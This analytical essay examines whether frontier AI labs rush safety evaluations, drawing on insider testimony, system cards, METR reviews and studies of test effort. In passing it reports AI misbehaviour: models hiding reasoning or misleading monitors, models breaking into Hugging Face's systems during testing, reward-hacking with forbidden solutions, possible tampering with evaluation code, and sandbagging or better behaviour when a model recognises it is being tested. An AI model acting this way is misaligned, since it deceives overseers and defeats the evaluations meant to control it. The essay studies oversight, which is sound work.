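Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised a different problem in the same article. OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models specially trained for dangerous tasks, for example on virology data. It had done this expensive form of elicitation only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that the safety report for o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI said there was no agreed recipe for this kind of testing and that it was confident in its methods.

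In *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable*, Adler praised OpenAI's commitment but said that public reports left it unclear whether the company was following through. His criticism does not depend on inside knowledge, and readers can check those reports, so it is easier to assess than an anonymous complaint. It also shows why counting days of testing isn't enough, since a longer testing window would not help if nobody paid for the training.

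### Days and effort

Evaluators can do a lot of work in a short window. Nine 20-hour days come to 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks, and dry runs for GPT-4o let evaluators do some of the preparation before the model arrived. According to miclchen, outside red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, had been using snapshots since early March. But exhausted people make mistakes, and long hours don't speed up trials with human participants.

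GPT-4's testers may have had access for six months without testing it full time, so the fall from six months to a week probably overstates the loss of effort. The published testimony doesn't include the hours, staff numbers or computing budgets needed to work out by how much.

In Axios' July 2026 report *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits, so a tester with a week of access could spend much of it waiting.

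Money limits testing too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that buying information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. One AI company dismissed this concern, suggesting that its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

Axios did not name the testers who complained about time and quoted no AI company responding to that complaint. The details about shared access suggest they worked outside the companies, so the report is weak evidence about in-house teams. Published figures make the complaint plausible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that April, by miclchen's count. Under the EU's Code of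 Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Outside testers can withhold their approval. Apollo Research, another evaluation organization, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Anthropic released the model anyway. An employee who declined to run a test would be refusing a task from their employer, though the refusal might do more to delay the release if the company's framework required that test.

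Some evaluators think the argument about time before release is becoming outdated. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. On that view, evaluators need to start earlier, and an extra month just before release would come too late.

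### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

The Post's sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, and Fortune's because they feared breaking nondisclosure agreements. These reasons are understandable, but readers can't tell what job an anonymous source did. The Post's three sources, Fortune's unnamed sources and the Financial Times' eight may also include some of the same people, so adding them up could count someone twice.

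Unhappy insiders are also more likely to call a reporter. An evaluator who had enough time and saw executives act on the results has nothing newsworthy to report. The testimony can therefore show that some evaluators felt rushed, but it is a poor guide to how many did, or how often.

Other pressures keep complaints out of the news. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks despite confidentiality agreements. Outside testers depend on companies' goodwill for access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side", and blamed this dependence for short testing windows and limited access. The people who speak may be unusually critical, while others with similar complaints stay silent, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

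The details that companies concede are the most reliable. OpenAI's representative confirmed that GPT-4o was tested in a single week, and the company acknowledged in 2025 that it had shortened its tests. No company has confirmed the claims that managers ignored safety or that a model was released above a threshold.

There seems to be much less testimony of this kind about Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies, but Strait was speaking about self-regulation in general. Axios' *AI+* (2026) noted a run of departures from xAI that February, which is not evidence about its testing. Google reported that outside groups had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. The lack of complaints does not show that evaluators at these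 companies have enough time, because reporters may have better contacts at OpenAI, or the other companies may have fewer evaluators to complain.

### Resignations

Testimony from former staff is easier to judge when they use their names, because readers can see what they worked on and when they left. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI days after the GPT-4o launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Leike had co-led Superalignment, a team researching how to control future AI systems, and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. The statement is credible evidence of a senior-level dispute over priorities, but it contains no details about the GPT-4o tests.

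In a podcast interview that the Post quoted, William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had left OpenAI in February 2024, so the pattern must have begun before GPT-4o, and his remark can't confirm what happened in May.

Adler, who had led safety work for product launches at OpenAI, left the company in late 2024. Adler's resignation statement, reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), was mostly about competition. It called the race toward human-level AI "a very risky gamble" and said that even a responsible company faces pressure to speed up when others cut corners. In April 2025, Adler proposed in *Clear-Eyed AI* a minimum testing period for the most advanced models, so that careful companies would not fall behind. Attributing the rush to competition puts less blame on evaluators,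 since a company that gave its own team more time would still face rivals that didn't.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of his criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried than junior ones. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow AI development.

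These statements show that some current employees are alarmed too, and that some Anthropic staff feel able to criticize the company openly. But none of the statements is an account of a particular evaluation, and someone can believe that AI development is reckless while thinking that last month's biology tests were sound. Giving up a job is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show that the person knows how well colleagues tested a model.

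### Doubts about unreleased models

By late 2026, insiders were complaining about more than a lack of time. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026), a source said the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about developing more powerful models safely. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

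The sources said that these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

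"Many employees" is not a measured share of the workforce, and Mills did not say how many of the sources were evaluators. Still, with two dozen sources across two companies, the story is unlikely to reflect only a few personal grievances. If the sources are right about the models, longer testing would help only up to a point, because another month of testing can't rule out a dangerous ability in a model that conceals what it is doing.

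The report also complicates the charge that safety staff merely approve what executives want to sell. The companies had not released these models, which sources said they were struggling to make safe enough. It isn't clear whether evaluators' findings, executives' caution or something else was holding the models back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's own use of a model carries risks too.

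## What system cards and safety frameworks disclose about rushed testing

System cards and safety frameworks are easier to assess than anonymous complaints because a company puts its name on them and readers can return to them later. But the company also chooses what to include. As with the testimony, its admissions are stronger evidence than its assurances, and many of those admissions appear far from the conclusions they qualify.

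### Time pressure in the Opus 4.6 card

The most direct admission is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyze results and fix problems. If the model had harmful aims, it could have tampered with that software. Anthropic warned that while development schedules stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

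Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular if the model worked on the tests that would have revealed those goals, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the passage which tests the model worked on.

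Relying on the model also had benefits. Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results across its tests of autonomous work, which exposed grading failures and badly formatted submissions. The comparison also showed Opus 4.6 using forbidden solutions in a programming task, a problem that staff had caught in the previous model only by reading transcripts. Anthropic argued that the errors didn't change the overall picture, since it ran every test 30 times and usually reported the best score. A hurried team may well check more with this help than without it.

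Readers know that Anthropic's staff felt rushed, but the company's account of the release decision doesn't give the date when evaluators received the final candidate or the number of days they had with it. The card does give times for some pieces of work. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had one week to probe the model's knowledge of biological weapons, but the paragraph about its work contains no result.

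### Tests that the model had outgrown

Anthropic had built a set of tasks to show that a model was still well short of automating AI research. Opus 4.6 crossed the thresholds on most of them. On a second set, it scored 0.612; a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic confidently rule out that capability. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604. Anthropic concluded that the first set was no longer useful for ruling out the capability and said it would stop using it.

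The description of that first set still calls the tests "load-bearing", and another sentence credits Opus 4.6's gains in creative biology to Opus 4.5. Both look like text left over from an earlier card. They suggest hurried editing, but they aren't evidence that anyone ran the tests badly.

On page 13, Anthropic states that the model does not cross the threshold for AI research. On page 185, it calls the case for this conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model" and describes "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". It also expected, with high probability, that near-future models could cross the threshold. The early pages warn that confident rule-outs are getting harder, so Anthropic wasn't hiding the problem, but the later passage is much more specific about how little margin the company thought it had.

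The automated biology tests had also become too easy to be useful. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set, and it beat the human expert baseline on another test. The remaining option was trials with people, which are hard to speed up.

In one of these trials, experts with doctorates wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18, so a higher count means the model helped less. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5. In its opening summary, Anthropic reported that the newer model had been slightly less helpful.

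But the participants using Opus 4.6 had three days, while those using Opus 4.5 had four. Anthropic acknowledged on page 178 that the shorter test may explain some of the apparent decline in the model's ability.

Anthropic had also changed its threshold for an important warning, from an average below 4.5 failures in earlier rounds to one below 1.8 for Opus 4.6. The change makes it easier to declare that a model does not reach the warning level. Anthropic said that, after further analysis and expert advice, it thought the stricter figure better represented the obstacles someone would face in a real laboratory.

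Neither change seems to have altered the verdict, since 6.6 failures and the result for Opus 4.5 with an extra day were both well above the old and new thresholds. The new threshold could matter for a later model, because an average of three failures would have triggered the old warning but not the new one.

### The survey of 16 employees

Because its automated research tests were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached its capability threshold for AI research. Anthropic asked them whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would more likely than not make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. In the headline result, none of the 16 thought so.

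Their first answers were different. Eleven considered it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two believed the model could already do the job. Several of the five in the last two groups had also given answers that seemed to conflict with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Staff running the survey contacted all five. According to Anthropic, each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic after reconsidering.

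It was reasonable to ask people to explain contradictory answers. But Anthropic describes no follow-up with the eleven who said no, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question or might have changed their minds if asked again. Questioning only one side again could shift the result in only that side's disfavor. The five were also reconsidering an answer that would have made a release harder for their employer. Nothing in the card suggests that anyone pressured them, but it would have been better to ask everyone follow-up questions.

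Even a genuine zero would leave some doubt. If one in eight of the company's technical staff thought the model could replace a new researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 12% of the time. This sample also wasn't random, because it deliberately included infrastructure and maintenance staff, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude. Anthropic said heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but also that it is hard to judge a model without much experience using it.

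The original answers do not show that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected a model at that level to get many yes answers from most or all of the company's technical areas, and five out of 16 may not meet that description. But Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed its conclusion.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the danger from Opus 4.6 automating research was low. A later review by the nonprofit evaluator METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR considered the report's staff survey, apparently the same one, weak evidence because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

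METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced a researcher. There were hints of this in the survey, where the median respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 100%, with estimated increases ranging from 30% to 700%. For a company worried about AI progress moving faster than its safety work, this may have been a more important result than the headline one.

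### One model's review of another's assessment

Time pressure came up again with the next Opus model, Opus 4.7. Before releasing it, Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. Mythos Preview also had access to relevant internal staff discussions.

*Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary published by longform.social, describes a review that Anthropic included in the card. The review noted that Anthropic had put the assessment together under time pressure, and that the evidence from the company's own use of Opus 4.7 was thinner than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed.

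The review also mentioned open questions about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioral audit mentioned evaluation. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, its deceptive behavior increased more than that of earlier models. Anthropic thought this needed further work and had not fully resolved it before release.

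Anthropic's overall assessment of alignment risk, quoted in thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, was "very low", although higher than for some earlier models. A hurried assessment may still be right. But a finding that a model behaves well partly because it recognizes a test makes every other behavioral result harder to interpret, and extra weeks of work could have helped with this.

A review of an AI model is not independent when the model's developer also built the reviewer and wrote its instructions. Mythos Preview's text may also have repeated complaints that staff had already made in the internal discussions, in which case it adds little beyond publishing them. Anthropic's agreement is more valuable evidence because it confirms that its own staff considered the work hurried.

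Anthropic disclosed the length of one testing window. With Mythos Preview in 2026, it introduced a 24-hour delay before employees could use the model in tools that let it act on its own. A team ran about a dozen lightweight checks during that time. This safeguard was for internal use, so it doesn't show how long evaluators had before a public release. Twenty-four hours is little time for research but may be enough to catch an obviously dangerous model. Without the delay, employees would have been using the model without these checks.

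### OpenAI's card for Astra

The headline finding in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is less reassuring than those in Anthropic's cards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) begins by stating that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

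More testing time would not overturn a finding like this, so readers now have to trust OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are strong enough. A short testing window could weaken that claim, because attackers may find ways around the safeguards that testers did not have time to try.

Before the release, OpenAI promised to publish details of its tests in the card at launch, and it published the card on time. According to the card's changelog (OpenAI, 2026), the company added a note on September 22 that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, with Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. On September 29, it added an appendix about Dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra.

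The first addition could mean that the original tests weren't good enough, or that OpenAI kept improving them when it could have stopped. Either way, customers had been using Astra for almost three weeks by then. A dated changelog at least shows which results OpenAI reported at launch and which came later. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 also has one, which records changes made in the first week.

### Cards that came late or never

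Some companies have released models without a system card, so outsiders could not compare the companies' headline claims with the caveats. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, but its system card is dated August 8, so the public waited twelve weeks to read about the hurried tests. By then, the card could still inform customers who were deciding whether to adopt the model, but it was too late for anyone to use it to question the launch.

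Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Members of the public could already use the first version, which Google had described as experimental. That label might have justified the delay if only a few testers had had access. In August, a group of British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international commitments on safety testing.

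OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model. This may have been a sensible judgment about risk, but it meant OpenAI alone decided which models needed a system card.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a card, and published one dated August 20. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic safety researcher, called the launch without safety documentation "reckless". Marks added that other companies' practices had problems too, but that they at least did something to assess safety before release and wrote down what they found.

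A late card doesn't show that the tests were late or poor. GPT-4o's evaluators worked on the model before launch, and a company may need weeks to check a document or remove hazardous details. But if outsiders can't read the results at launch, the company can claim to have tested the model without exposing that claim to criticism. Critics who object to evaluators lending credibility should probably worry more about a short assurance with no card than about a card full of caveats.

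California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to state how long testing lasted. A company could therefore meet these requirements after testing a model for a weekend, as long as it reported the results and had followed its own framework.

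### Faster tests and riskier rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows for faster testing. It distinguishes "scalable evaluations", which can run automatically, from deeper studies with human experts. OpenAI presented its growing set of automated tests as a way to keep up with more frequent improvements to its models.

A company can run an automated test on every snapshot, repeat it after a small change and compare models on the same scale, none of which is practical with a three-day trial of biologists. Automated testing works best when a low score reliably means that a dangerous ability is absent. Opus 4.6 shows how quickly that can stop being true. Once a model passes the automated tests, the company must build harder ones or use slower methods, even though it may have planned its releases around the fast ones.

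Under the same framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming that the risks have changed. It must also judge that the relaxation would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Critics can reasonably argue that this clause lets competition weaken a safety policy. If several companies adopted similar clauses, each could lower its standards a little after the others did. OpenAI argues that a safeguard does little good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, and Anthropic makes a similar argument about "marginal risk." The required public acknowledgment would also let outsiders know that OpenAI had used the clause.

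The clause allows weaker safeguards but not shorter tests. If anything, it would give evaluators more to do, because someone would have to establish how dangerous the rival's model was and how well its safeguards worked. But even if evaluators correctly reported that a model had reached the High threshold, executives could still release it with less protection than the framework normally requires at that level.

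OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by August 2026, so the clause may not last in this form.

### METR's disagreement over the August 2026 report

Readers of a system card can rarely compare it with what the company knew privately, but in autumn 2026 METR was able to do so for one part of an Anthropic document.

The document was the company's second Risk Report, a 186-page report published in August 2026. Among other things, it considered whether AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's own research dramatically. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the company's threshold for this as making two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Like a rule-out, a finding that it had not yet reached the threshold therefore gave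 the company more time to prepare.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

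The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR later estimated how much faster the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025. Its main result was 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Data like these cannot show that the company was just below a threshold of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July.

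METR agreed with Anthropic, however, that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. They disagreed about how close the models were to a warning threshold and how clearly the public report conveyed the uncertainty.

The review came with a longer study of the company's progress, for which METR spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate is for October, so it can't by itself prove that a statement about July's models was wrong. The stronger evidence against the August report is that its private version contained a doubt that the public version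 omitted.

A company that reports only on the models it releases can also leave outsiders with an outdated view of how fast it is progressing, even if each report is accurate. METR's data included unreleased models. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in a recent system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9.

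METR's correction is itself harder to check because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the longer study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged this. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the public now has to rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

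In this case, Anthropic had the relevant estimate and recorded its doubt, but published a more confident sentence. Haste doesn't seem to explain that, and more time for the evaluators would not have fixed it. An outsider who was allowed to read both versions could point out the difference, but only after almost three months.

### What the caveats are worth

Companies' admissions can support opposite conclusions. A charitable reading is that evaluators disclose weaknesses in their work to inform readers. A more suspicious reading is that a caveat lets the release go ahead and protects the company afterwards, because the company can say it disclosed the problem.

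The charitable reading explains why the documents contain so much that a public relations department would cut. No law required Anthropic to publish the original split among the 16 employees or its agreement that the Opus 4.7 assessment was hurried. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes being skeptical of these reports at first, then persuaded by how much Anthropic voluntarily revealed, some of it alarming. The August report, for instance, disclosed a gap in the company's safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, the gap went unnoticed for eleven months and led Anthropic to raise its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

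That disclosure also shows that even a candid company can't warn readers about a weakness it hasn't found. Its earlier rating was too favorable, but the company did not know that at the time.

Counting admissions would also be a poor way to rank companies, because a 200-page card contains more material for critics than a six-page one, and a company that releases a model without a card gives them none. If journalists and politicians punish only the weaknesses that companies disclose, evaluators who want to be frank will find it harder to persuade their employers to let them.

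The best evidence for the suspicious reading is that admissions of rushed testing rarely seem to have delayed anything. Anthropic called its research rule-out for Opus 4.6 tenuous and released the model. It admitted to time pressure in that model's system card and agreed that there was time pressure again with Opus 4.7. A company that considered hurried testing a serious defect might have scheduled the next round differently. Anthropic may have tried to allow more time and then used it for harder tests, but the published accounts don't include the dates needed to check.

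Some caveats did have consequences. Doubt about the research threshold led to the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which METR examined in February and Anthropic then revised. METR (2026) expected the public version to eventually resemble a new draft it received on March 3. METR had also complained that the February Risk Report left out the possibility of AI speeding up research before fully automating it. The August report discussed that possibility at length, though METR's complaint may not have been the reason.

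In these cases, admitting doubt led to more documents and better arguments and gave outsiders something specific to criticize, but it did not give evaluators more time before the release. The charitable reading fits the people who wrote the caveats fairly well, since it is hard to see why else they would volunteer so much. It fits the release schedule less well, because METR's review of the sabotage report appeared on March 12, about five weeks after customers began using Opus 4.6.

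## Measurements of what a short test misses

A reader can learn from a system card that evaluators felt hurried, but not what they would have found with more time. Researchers can get a better idea of that by testing the same model repeatedly with different amounts of effort.

Effort changes the result because hard tasks take many steps. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may use in one attempt. A model trying to break into a network may need millions of tokens to run commands, read the output and recover from mistakes. If it reaches the cap halfway, evaluators record a failure, even though it might have succeeded with a higher cap.

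### Larger computing budgets

Much of the evidence on token budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with Irregular, which runs similar evaluations. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a selection of its private hacking tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount.

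An attempt under the 50-million cap cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Testing becomes expensive because evaluators must repeat many tasks many times. An attacker with access to the same model might need only one success, so evaluators who set a much lower cap could miss what an amateur could afford to do.

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated the longest hacking tasks that models could complete with an 80% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest ones first. A simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

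AISI acknowledges that a cap of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do. It has used that cap because models otherwise succeed so often on its tasks that it can't calculate a time. A low cap is sensible for comparing models, but a low score under one is poor evidence that a model lacks a capability.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested more than hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold and let them submit answers repeatedly. They compared scores at compute budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at larger budgets.

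| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

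The FrontierMath average covers only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. Models gained little on the two software benchmarks, perhaps because evaluators already allow large budgets for them. The medical result is more surprising, because scores leveled off within a very small budget.

AISI suggests that computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. A model planning how to grow a virus has no laboratory to test the plan in. The hacking results therefore may not carry over to biological weapons work, which none of these experiments tested.

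Even in hacking, a model that runs out of tokens might have failed anyway. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but solved almost no additional tasks with much larger budgets. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets helped models attack systems but didn't meaningfully help them investigate attacks as defenders.

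McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tend to make better use of large budgets. A cap that made evaluators only slightly underestimate one model may make them underestimate its successor much more, so they can't safely keep the old settings to save time.

### Scaffolds and engineering work

The amount of work evaluators put in can also change the result. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR returned to a benchmark in which models speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out AI calculations on specialized chips. The original testers had used a minimal scaffold and spent less than $1 per problem. The best results from three models were code that ran 1.05 times as fast. METR spent about four engineer-weeks, built a better scaffold and allowed up to 300 attempts per problem. With these changes, the same three models produced code that ran 1.81 times as fast.

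METR had also removed some flawed tasks and added harder ones, so the comparison isn't exact. But scores were still rising after 200 attempts, which suggests that the models hadn't reached their limit even then.

Anthropic also gave Opus 4.6 a kernel task. With the standard scaffold, the model's best program ran 190 times as fast as the original, just short of the 200-fold speedup that Anthropic estimated would take a person about 8 hours. With an experimental scaffold, the model reached a 427-fold speedup, well past the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of human work. Evaluators with only the standard scaffold would have equated the model's work with about one working day of human effort, when it could do at least a working week's.

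Anthropic took this as a sign that existing tools, more than the model itself, were limiting some of its ability. However, both figures are best scores on one task, and both exceeded Anthropic's threshold of 100 times, so the better scaffold didn't change the verdict on that test.

More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. It found no statistically significant difference between scaffolds in the length of tasks that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40 but changed success rates by at most 8 percentage points.

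METR's kernel scaffold probably helped so much because it measured each program's speed and let models build on the best of many attempts. Claude Code and Codex offered less that was new, and their makers designed them mainly for people who check in on the work. A month of elicitation could help a lot or hardly at all, and evaluators may not know which until they try.

### Testing specially trained versions

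Adler argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies underestimate their models' risks if they don't test versions specially trained for dangerous tasks. On this view, testing the ordinary model can't show how capable it could become at, say, designing a new bioweapon if someone trained it to do so.

Small experiments support the premise that a short test can miss abilities that further training would bring out. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, a model with downloadable weights, on hacking, which raised its first-attempt success rate on one set of challenges from 2.0% to 7.7%. Giving the untrained model a second attempt raised its rate only to 3.0%. METR trained GPT-4o on 1,200 good kernel solutions, which closed almost all of its gap with the newer o3-mini on the few tasks tested.

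One commenter on Adler's post said they had helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022 and had warned then that it would be "worse than useless" if companies never made fine-tuning an important part of it. Another objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep inventing better scaffolds. Adler largely agreed but replied that companies sometimes have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

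A company could also answer that outsiders can't retrain a closed model on dangerous material without its help. Adler's worst case would then matter mainly if someone stole the model or the company later released its weights. That is a reason to rank the risk lower, but a company that relies on it is making a claim about its security as well as its model.

Companies now do part of what Adler wanted. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards on two benchmarks for turning known software flaws into working attacks, and reported scores of 100% and 42.4%. It then built a test from newer flaws in case the older ones were in Astra's training data. Anthropic tested "helpful-only" snapshots of Opus 4.6. Removing safeguards stops a model from refusing but doesn't train it in dangerous skills.

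One of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded promises fine-tuning "to improve performance on the capability being evaluated." The graders wanted more detail, such as how much computation the company would use for it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the right amount of elicitation an open question. It proposes an effort comparable to that of a motivated bad actor, but says there will always be some way to improve a model's performance.

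### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods assume that a model does as well as it can. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption, because a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability.

Repeating such a test only repeats its misleading result. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration of search times, a quarter of dangerous models hid their ability from every test. Evaluators could never catch more than 75% of them, and even an endless search that found nothing would leave a risk of 2.7%.

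Evaluators look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it is aware of being tested. OpenAI checks for "verbalized metagaming," in which a model reasons about matters such as how it will be graded, but has warned that this reasoning may not stay visible as training continues. Anthropic has instead looked for awareness inside the model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, internal signals suggested that Claude Mythos Preview considered it might be in a test.

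Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the caveats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring, and that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." Running the same tests for another month would not remove that caveat.

More realistic tests may help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that imitates a model's ordinary work. None of the models they tested could reliably distinguish the resulting transcripts from those of real use, though the study still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. Redesigning a test in this way takes time, but evaluators can do much of the work before a new model arrives.

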